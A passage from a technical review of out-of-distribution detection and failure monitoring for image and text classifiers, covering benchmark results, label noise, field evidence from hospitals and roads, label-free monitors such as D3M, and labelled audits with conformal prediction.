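ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but lost to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, the cleaner set, where none of the nine detectors beat MSP by more than a point. A figure below 50 in the last column means that the detector usually ranked a painting of a known object as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of a new object, a mistake MSP made least often.

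Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit's small advantage over MSP came from ranking the classifier's mistakes on known classes higher. It ranked new classes no lower than MSP did. Ranking those mistakes higher counts as success when every ID image should pass, but a user who wants to catch errors would be worse off, as the third column shows.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Because these networks have learned nothing, the detectors' scores should not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detectors still flagged blurred photographs and accepted noisy ones, but they performed at chance on ImageNet-OOD. Evidently the scores respond to simple image properties even before training.

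The evidence against newer detectors is strong for these networks but does not cover pretrained transformers. When used with pretrained transformers, Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat MSP on NINCO. Pretraining probably explains part of this disagreement. The choice of images may also explain some of it, because more than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, whose photographs have a different source from ImageNet's.

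The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 adds corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID images. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10%, and for MSP it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a person would still recognize a dog in a blurred photograph. However, the ResNet-50 classified only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, so a detector that accepted the whole set would also accept wrong answers on the other 46%.

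### Wrong labels in the training data

Benchmarks mostly use carefully labelled training sets, but a company may pay online crowd workers to label its images. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they used crowd workers' labels, of which 9%, 17% or 40% were wrong depending on how the labels were selected. They also used clothing photographs from shopping websites, with 38% of the labels wrong. They used seven datasets as OOD data.

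When 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and networks fell by more than 5%. The table gives each detector's AUROC (%) on its best network.

| Wrong labels | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.3 | 96.1 | 94.5 |
| 9% | 85.2 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| 17% | 85.1 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 86.7 | 88.6 |

Mahalanobis distance did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%, so small differences in these results mean little. Scores based on distances between features generally performed best, but Gram's performance depended heavily on the network and was often worse than guessing on two of the three network designs.

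Part of the decline has a simple arithmetical cause. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of ID images, the AUROC of any detector is a weighted average:

$$A = a \, A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ measures how well the detector separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ measures the same for misclassified ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 0.5 for MSP, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.95, the overall AUROC is 0.93 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 60% accuracy, even though the detector separates each kind of ID image from OOD images equally well in both cases.

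This weakens the claim that a more accurate classifier detects new classes better, since accuracy alone changes the figure. An $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.5 is harmless if a person reviews every doubtful answer, because mistakes and new classes should then both get low scores. But it is a defect for someone who wants to collect examples of new classes, because they would be mixed with ordinary mistakes.

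Pretraining did not remove the problem. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on half the classes in each of two datasets, one of birds and one of aircraft, with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Detection of the remaining classes got worse on both datasets.

### Errors as the target

Jaeger and colleagues followed their objection to OOD tests with FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares how well methods from several research fields catch classifier errors. It has six training sets and tests each classifier on ordinary images and on several kinds of shift. It scores methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate on accepted images averaged over coverage levels. In tests with new classes, the benchmark excludes in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong, so accepting them doesn't improve a detector's score.

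The next table gives this average error rate, in per cent, for a vision transformer. Lower is better.

| Training data | Change in the test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | artificial damage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | new sub-classes of known classes | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| BREEDS, from ImageNet | new sub-classes of known classes | 10.5 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
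| CIFAR-100 | new classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | new classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 20.8 | 20.5 | 18.5 |

Softmax confidence was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. Mahalanobis distance, then the leading method for near-OOD detection, improved results on new classes but worsened them elsewhere. Three methods designed to estimate confidence struggled to beat softmax even on the datasets used in their original papers.

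"Softmax confidence" here covers both plain MSP and an average over 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. On tissue slides whose source had shifted, the vision transformer's average error rate was 6% with plain MSP and 30% with the averaged version. The overall result therefore supports plain MSP as a sensible default, but not every softmax-based score.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many researchers may have accidentally worsened MSP's results. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds the confidence to exactly 1 when the top logit leads the others by more than about 17. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers, so MSP could not rank them. Storing the numbers with 64 bits raised its AUROC for failure prediction from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than most new detectors offer.

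### Predicting accuracy without labels

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a classifier's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled images without judging each answer. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. For example, if the classifier is right on 80% of the validation images and 80% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 55% of the new images exceed that threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 55%.

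*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of which were text datasets. For each dataset, it compared a method's ranking of the models with their ranking by actual accuracy. It called a method effective if the rank correlation exceeded 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Shifted data | Change | Effective methods, of 10 | Correlation for ATC |
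|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial damage | 9 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-C | artificial damage | 4 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet-C | artificial damage | 2 | 0.62 |
| NICO++ | new backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 5 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam | new camera locations | 0 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | birds on the unusual background | 1 | 0.22 |
| CheXpert | one group of patients | 1 | 0.05 |

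Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. Their results roughly support this, but nearly all the methods worked on the real backgrounds of NICO++, and few worked on the synthetic corruptions of TinyImageNet-C. Earlier papers had mostly tested their methods on synthetic sets, which made the methods look better than they are.

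The worst results came from three datasets that each test a group for which a familiar shortcut fails. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks confidently label blond men "not blond". Accuracy falls sharply while confidence stays high, so any method that relies on confidence predicts wrongly. Ming and colleagues describe the same kind of error in networks that label bald men as grey-haired. However, the CelebA test has only 180 images, so chance also affects the true ranking of the models.

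One of the ten methods, based on energy, had a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C. Reversing its ranking would make it effective there, but its correlation was positive on several other datasets, so a user without labels could not know whether to reverse it.

### What a benchmark figure means in use

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. A detector with an FPR@95 of 60% accepts 6,000 of the 10,000 OOD inputs and flags the other 4,000. It also flags 49,500 (5%) of the 990,000 ID inputs. Only about 7% of its 53,500 flags are correct. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need almost 450 hours to find the 4,000 OOD inputs among them.

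In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and $f$ is the FPR@95, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

If ID and OOD inputs were equally common, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Benchmarks are much closer to this balance. OpenOOD tests ImageNet classifiers on 45,000 ID images and 49,000 OOD images from SSB-hard alone.

In the next table, the share of OOD inputs stays at 1% and the detector varies. The last row uses the reversed FPR@95, which is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Both OpenOOD and Domain Bench report this version.

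| Detector | OOD inputs accepted | Flags | Right flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 of 60% | 6,000 | 53,500 | 7% |
| FPR@95 of 10% | 1,000 | 58,500 | 15% |
| FPR@95 of 0% | 0 | 59,500 | 17% |
| OpenOOD's FPR@95 of 60% | 500 | 603,500 | 2% |

If 10,000 of a million inputs are OOD, about five in six flags are false alarms even for a detector with a perfect FPR@95, because its threshold rejects 5% of the ID inputs. A threshold that accepted 99.9% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms from 49,500 to 990, but it would also accept more OOD inputs, and FPR@95 does not measure how many.

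New classes may not be the main source of errors. If the classifier is right on 95% of ID inputs, it gets 49,500 wrong. A detector that flags 5% of these mistakes, the same share as for ID inputs overall, accepts about 47,000 of them, compared with 6,000 OOD inputs. Someone deploying this classifier would gain more from a score that ranks ordinary mistakes low. FD-Shifts makes this argument for MSP.

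Benchmark training data also differs from the training data of deployed classifiers. Most of the training sets here contain many kinds of object, so good results on them would not show that some single-domain classifiers fail on other kinds of image.

Researchers know a benchmark's shifts in advance. The test sets are public, and researchers see results on them while designing detectors, so some improvements probably reflect features specific to those test sets. The tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test sets, though Zhang and colleagues kept the classes separate. In deployment, a hospital can't tune a detector today on images from a scanner it will buy next year.

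### What benchmarks do well

A benchmark can change one thing at a time. It can replace only the detector while keeping the network and images fixed, or keep the detector and change only the labels, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did. Field data, the subject of the next section, rarely allow this. When a classifier moves to another hospital, the patients, equipment and staff habits all change.

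Shared data and code also make mistakes easier to find than they would be in each company's private tests. Bitterwolf and his co-authors could check other people's test images because they were public, and all 20 detectors in the label noise study came from OpenOOD.

When papers share results, one error can spread through many of them. *RankOOD* reports figures for MSP and CIDER on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 that match OpenOOD's to every digit given, so the two sets almost certainly come from the same runs.

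Benchmarks are most reliable for ruling detectors out. A developer has good reason to drop a detector before collecting field data if it accepts every black image, or if it can't beat MSP on clean test sets with the network the developer plans to use.

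## Evidence from hospitals, roads and other places of use

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes either from labelled data, which researchers collect in hospitals, clinics or forests and use to test classifiers afterwards, or from the records of systems that people already rely on. Tests on labelled data give exact error rates but show little about consequences, because nobody acted on the classifiers' answers. Records do show consequences, but they rarely include correct labels for the inputs that raised no alarm, and any inputs the detector missed are among these.

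### New hospitals and new cameras

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose shifts also occur in practice. One, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier decides whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, and the test uses a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals differ in their patients, stains and scanners, and earlier work suggests the stain matters most.

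Another, iWildCam, contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The classifier assigns each photograph to one of 182 animal species. Photographs from a new camera differ in background, angle and light, and some species are more common at its site than at the training sites.

Both are mainly covariate shifts. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy on Camelyon17 and macro F1 on iWildCam. For one species, F1 combines the share $P$ of its labels that are right with the share $R$ of its photographs that the classifier finds:

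$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 60% of a classifier's "leopard" labels are right and it finds 40% of the leopards, its F1 for leopards is 0.48. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Measure, % | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

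Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. At the new hospital, the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On Camelyon17, three training methods designed for shifts all had lower average accuracy than ordinary training, and the best of them on iWildCam raised macro F1 only to 32.8%.

The Camelyon17 drop may overstate the effect of the shift, because the two figures come from different hospitals and the new hospital's slides may be harder to classify. The iWildCam comparison is fairer because its many cameras were split at random between training and testing. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets on which performance drops and left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in object recognition for driving. WILDS therefore shows that a classifier can perform much worse in a new place, but it can't be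 used to estimate how often this happens.

A classifier can also fail badly without being moved to a new place. On a dataset of online comments, a toxic-language classifier was 92% accurate overall. When the comments were split by the demographic group they mentioned and their true label, its accuracy on the worst subset was 56%. Comments that mention these groups also occur in the training data, so there is no good reason for an OOD detector to flag them.

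These figures all measure errors in general, not confident errors specifically. *ODP-Bench* found that none of ten label-free methods could reliably rank models by their accuracy at new cameras in iWildCam, which gives some reason for concern.

### Skin conditions missing from the training labels

A dermatology classifier faces a semantic shift when a patient has a condition that was not in its training data. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested this on 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants had taken up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras, and dermatologists supplied the diagnoses.

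The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each were the known classes. The other 199 were too rare for a classifier to learn individually, though together they made up about a fifth of the cases. Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so no rare condition in the test had appeared in training or tuning. The known and rare cases came from the same collection, so a detector could not tell them apart by the source of the photographs.

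The researchers compared ordinary scores with methods that train on the 68 rare conditions in the training group. One method adds a single class to the network for all of them. Another adds a separate class for each and sums their probabilities to get the OOD score. A photograph of an unseen condition may slightly resemble several rare ones. If the network spreads a probability of 0.6 over 20 of them, each gets only 0.03 on average, but the OOD score is still 0.6.

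The full method also rewards the network for putting an image on the right side of the line between known and rare conditions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sum_{k \in G(y)} p_k(x)$$

Here $G(y)$ is the group, known or rare, that contains the correct condition $y$. The table gives AUROC for unseen conditions and accuracy on the known ones, both as percentages.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
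|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One extra class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| One extra class per rare condition | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| The same with the group term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| Five networks of the last kind, with mixed pretraining | 83.0 | 76.3 |

Even the best method scored the unseen condition as more familiar than the known one in 17 of every 100 pairs. Mahalanobis distance did worse than plain MSP. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases in some classes, which makes it hard to estimate how 512 features vary together. Many deployed classifiers probably have the same problem, unlike those trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, which have plenty of images in every class.

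With too much weight on the group term ($\lambda = 1$), accuracy fell to 50.5% and AUROC to 71.3%, below MSP. Adding rare conditions to the training set raised AUROC steadily, from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the gain may come from quantity as much as variety.

Roy and colleagues also tested instance discrimination. They continued training an ImageNet network with SimCLR on unlabelled photographs of skin, then trained it to classify the conditions as before. AUROC was 77.2%, compared with 77.0% without this step, a difference within the variation between runs. A variant that treats different photographs of the same case as matches reached 78.8%. Training a network to tell single photographs apart may preserve details of pose and lighting that have little to do with the disease.

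Roy and colleagues point out that the task may be somewhat easier in a real clinic, where rare conditions from the training group would also turn up. But they removed cases with several conditions or several primary diagnoses, which a clinic cannot do. Their test data also came from the same sites as the training cases, so the study gives no evidence about clinics with other cameras or patients.

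### AI-text detectors on new topics

An AI-text detector classifies text as human-written or machine-written. Universities and publishers may use one to check essays or reviews on any topic, and a topic missing from its training data is a covariate shift.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on texts from ten sources such as restaurant reviews and news articles. They trained the detector ten times, each time leaving out one source and testing on it. The tests covered 10,000 texts, half written by humans and half by machines.

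The detector gave one of the two labels a probability of at least 0.95 for 99.4% of these texts, but only 69% of those answers were right. Almost all the errors were human texts labelled as machine-written. The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. This is the clearest evidence of confident errors in the field data, and sending answers below 0.95 to a person for review would have caught hardly any of them.

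The detector's "machine" labels would be less reliable in a class where most students write their own essays. If one essay in ten were machine-written and the error rates stayed the same, only about 15% of the essays labelled "machine" would be machine-written.

The detector's AUROC on the new topics still averaged 0.934, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks texts, not on where the threshold is set. Shen and colleagues therefore also report the share of machine-written texts it catches when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It caught 80% on familiar topics and an average of 59% on new ones, ranging from 87% on online debates to 27% on news articles. Even the 59% average assumes that human-written texts on the new topic are available for setting the threshold.

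New topics reduced performance more than new text generators did. On another dataset, with three labels (human, machine and mixed), Shen and colleagues trained on student theses and abstracts and tested on essays from an English-language exam.

| Test texts | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Familiar topics and generators | 93.7 |
| New generators | 92.7 |
| New topic | 72.7 |
| New topic and new generators | 67.7 |

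The new generators were similar to the language models used in training, so later models could cause a larger loss than the small one in the second row. Further training on a small labelled set from the new conditions raised the last two figures to 91.5% and 88.2%.

Detectors sometimes missed almost all machine-written texts when tested on an entirely different dataset. One trained on the ten sources caught 3.8% of the machine-written texts in the academic dataset while flagging 1% of the human-written ones. Another caught 4.2%, despite an AUROC of 0.920 on the same texts.

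Shen and colleagues then adapted the detector using ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts from the new topic, and combined the adapted version with the original. The share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 59% to 69%. But the combination gives the original more weight when the original is more certain. If the original assigns a human text a 0.99 probability of being machine-written and the adapted version assigns it 0, the combined score is still 0.97. The combination ranks texts better, but if the threshold stays at 0.95, it will still flag most of the human texts that the original most confidently misclassified.

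### Records of systems in use

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC for separating stays with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

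At the threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of its alerts, 12% were correct. Epic had developed the model with data from three health systems, so the patients and their care differed from those in the training data, but different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the drop in performance. Researchers found the failure by later comparing the model's scores with diagnoses. It was a silent failure, because the missed patients had low scores and staff got no sign from the model that anything was wrong. It is unclear whether an OOD detector would have helped, because nobody established that the missed patients were unlike those in the training data.

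The same hospital switched the model off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to spurious alerts after Covid-19 changed the hospital's patients. Fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. The alerts made this failure easy to notice, so a hospital committee could act without waiting for a study.

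In this shift, "sepsis" and "no sepsis" were still the right labels, but a patient with the same temperature and pulse now had a different chance of sepsis. It therefore fits neither of the usual categories, covariate shift and semantic shift. A detector that uses only inputs can miss such a change, because each record may resemble records from the year before. It would help only if the new patients also differed in other ways that the model could detect.

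Google developed a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with a quality check that refuses images it cannot grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the system in Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the check refused 21% of 1,838 images. Some clinics had no properly dark room, so photographs came out dim or blurred.

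The check detected a covariate shift, as many researchers want an OOD detector to do. But a refusal could send a patient to a specialist at another hospital, even when a nurse considered the image readable, and AUROC doesn't measure that burden. The refusal rate measures how often the check rejected images, but not how many unsuitable images it accepted.

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, can detect poor visibility and respond to it properly. The agency cited four crashes in which a car using the system entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

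That question is about whether a product already on the road can detect covariate shift. The agency learned of the problem from crash reports, which are a late and incomplete way to monitor for it. The reports do not show how confident the software was, and opening an inquiry does not establish that there was a defect or what caused a crash.

None of these four records includes a count of the unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepted. To count them, someone would have to label a sample of accepted inputs, most of which would be ordinary. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector accepts 60% of those, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, a random sample of 500 accepted inputs would contain only about three OOD inputs.

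### Monitoring without labels

A hospital may not learn for weeks whether a prediction was right. A monitor that needs no labels can raise an alarm sooner, but it should ignore harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a monitor, called D3M. Like the Bayesian classifiers described earlier, it relies on disagreement between versions of a classifier. When two versions disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, and the classifier in use may be wrong too.

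1. **Training.** The developer trains a network whose last layer is Bayesian, so that for each input it gives a range of plausible logits instead of one set. The average prediction over this range is the classifier's answer.
2. **Calibration.** The developer draws a batch of $m$ unlabelled ID inputs that were not used for training. The program then samples $K$ alternative sets of answers $\hat y^{(k)}$ from the range and compares each with the classifier's answers $\bar y$. The batch's score is the largest share of disagreements:

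$$\phi = \max_{k} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}$$

3. The program repeats this for many batches and records the scores. They show how much disagreement is normal.
4. **Use.** It computes the same score for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the score reaches the level that only a share $\alpha$ of normal batches exceed.

Suppose a batch has 20 inputs, and three alternative sets of answers differ from the classifier's on 1, 3 and 2 of them. The score is the largest of these counts divided by the batch size, 3/20 or 0.15. If 90% of normal batches score below 0.25 and a batch from a new scanner scores 0.35, a monitor with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises an alarm. The monitor needs the network but not the original training data, which matters when those data are medical records.

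Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the percentage of batches that raised an alarm with $\alpha = 0.1$. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during use. CIFAR-10.1 is the later collection of images from CIFAR-10's classes.

| Monitor | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | Camelyon17, 20 inputs | Camelyon17, 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs |
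|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 | 74 |
| Detectron | 97 | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| Deep ensemble | 14 | 26 | 82 | 68 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 16 | 40 | 89 | 4 |

On Camelyon17, both disagreement methods usually needed only ten patches to detect the new hospital. Relative Mahalanobis distance detected it with 50 patches but missed the subtler change in CIFAR-10.1 almost every time. D3M was less reliable on records of heart patients from different hospitals. With 50 patients, it detected 69% of the shifts, and the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

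They also used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later six-month periods, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change. The patient data are real, but the researchers created the age shift themselves and ran the monitor on past records, so the results don't yet show how D3M performs in live use.

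More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no shift, a weekly check produces about five a year. An alarm also applies to a whole batch, so staff know to investigate but not which patients received wrong answers. The settings need care too, because the monitor raises an alarm for everything if the temperature, which makes the sampled answers more varied, is set too high.

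Confident errors are a more basic problem for D3M, because much of its disagreement score may simply reflect the classifier's average confidence. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian last layer produces versions of the classifier that mostly agree, so D3M adds variety by drawing each alternative answer at random from the softmax probabilities. If the versions have nearly the same logits, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the classifier's is about one minus the classifier's confidence, after adjusting for temperature.

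This would work well when a shift lowers confidence, as heavy snow or blur does. But the AI-text detector gave near-certain scores to about 99.4% of texts on new topics, so the monitor might well raise no alarm while the detector mislabelled most of the human texts. Nobody seems to have tested D3M on that case, though the test would be simple. Li and colleagues' experiment with a Bayesian last layer suggests the same weakness, because disagreement shrank as the amount of ID data grew.

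### What a small labelled audit adds

In an audit, people label a random sample of recent inputs, and even a small sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy has fallen to 70%, an audit of 50 inputs will usually put it between about 57% and 83%, well below the 93% measured on the Camelyon17 hospitals used in training. With 200 inputs, the range narrows to about 64% to 76%. Unlike a disagreement monitor, an audit does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

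A sample meant to find confident errors should come from the accepted answers. If people check 300 of these and find no errors, the error rate among all accepted answers is probably below 1%. But this average can hide frequent errors on a new camera or a rare disease that contributes few inputs.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use the labels to find where a classifier fails. They leave the old classifier unchanged and train a second, simpler model, the audit model, on part of the labelled sample to predict whether the old classifier's answer to an input is right. The audit model can use the input, the old classifier's confidence and the input's distance from the old training data, if those are available.

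Training an audit model is usually easier than retraining the classifier, because the audit model only has to learn where the classifier's existing answers are wrong. It also needs no assumption about the kind of shift and can find errors unrelated to any shift.

The rest of the labelled sample goes to conformal prediction, a method that answers with a set of labels instead of one. For a tissue patch, the set may be "tumour", "normal" or both, and both means that the system cannot decide. The method gives every label a score that is higher the less plausible the label is, and computes this score for the right labels of $n$ audited inputs. To cover the right label 90% of the time, it takes the score at position

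$$\lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

from the bottom as its limit. With 99 audited inputs, this is the 90th lowest score. A new input's set contains every label that scores no higher. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, as long as the audited and new inputs come from the same distribution.

However, the 90% is an average, so if nine in ten patches come from the old hospital, the sets could always be right there and always wrong at the new one and still meet the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues use the audit model to make this less likely. Suppose the old classifier labels a patch "tumour" with a confidence of 0.99, but the audit model gives that label only a 60% chance of being right. The method then replaces the old probabilities with 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.4 for "normal", so the set is more likely to contain both. If the audit model's estimate is below 50%, "normal" becomes the more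 probable label.

The audit model was tested on Camelyon17 with a classifier trained at one hospital. Of the new patches, 90% came from that hospital and 10% from another, and the audits had between 200 and 2,000 labels. All methods produced prediction sets that included the right label about 90% of the time overall. Ordinary conformal prediction and a version that first recalibrated its confidence both had too little coverage on patches where the old classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier on the audit labels gave needlessly large sets on both easy and hard patches. The audit model improved coverage where the old classifier was unreliable while keeping the sets small on average.

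This is encouraging because it catches confident errors that recalibrating the same scores leaves in place. Rabanser's analysis of the selective classification gap explains why, since calibration alone does not correct a wrong ranking. However, the test was reconstructed from stored data, with a mix of hospitals that the researchers chose.

The smallest audits give the audit model few errors to learn from. Of 200 random patches, about 20 would come from the new hospital, and if half the labels go to the audit model, it receives about ten of them. If the old classifier gets 70% of those right, the audit model has about three errors from the new hospital to train on. Zhou and colleagues name the method's dependence on a good audit model as its main limitation. A hospital that knows which scanner each image came from could sample the new scanner's images more heavily to estimate the error rate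 on them, but the simple conformal guarantee would then no longer apply to the overall mixture.

Audits can also reveal misuse of refusals. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service, while keeping its accuracy high. A lender could artificially lower its model's confidence on certain applicants and then use that as the reason to reject them. His defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proofs of how the model computed its answers, so an outsider can check whether the uncertainty is genuine.
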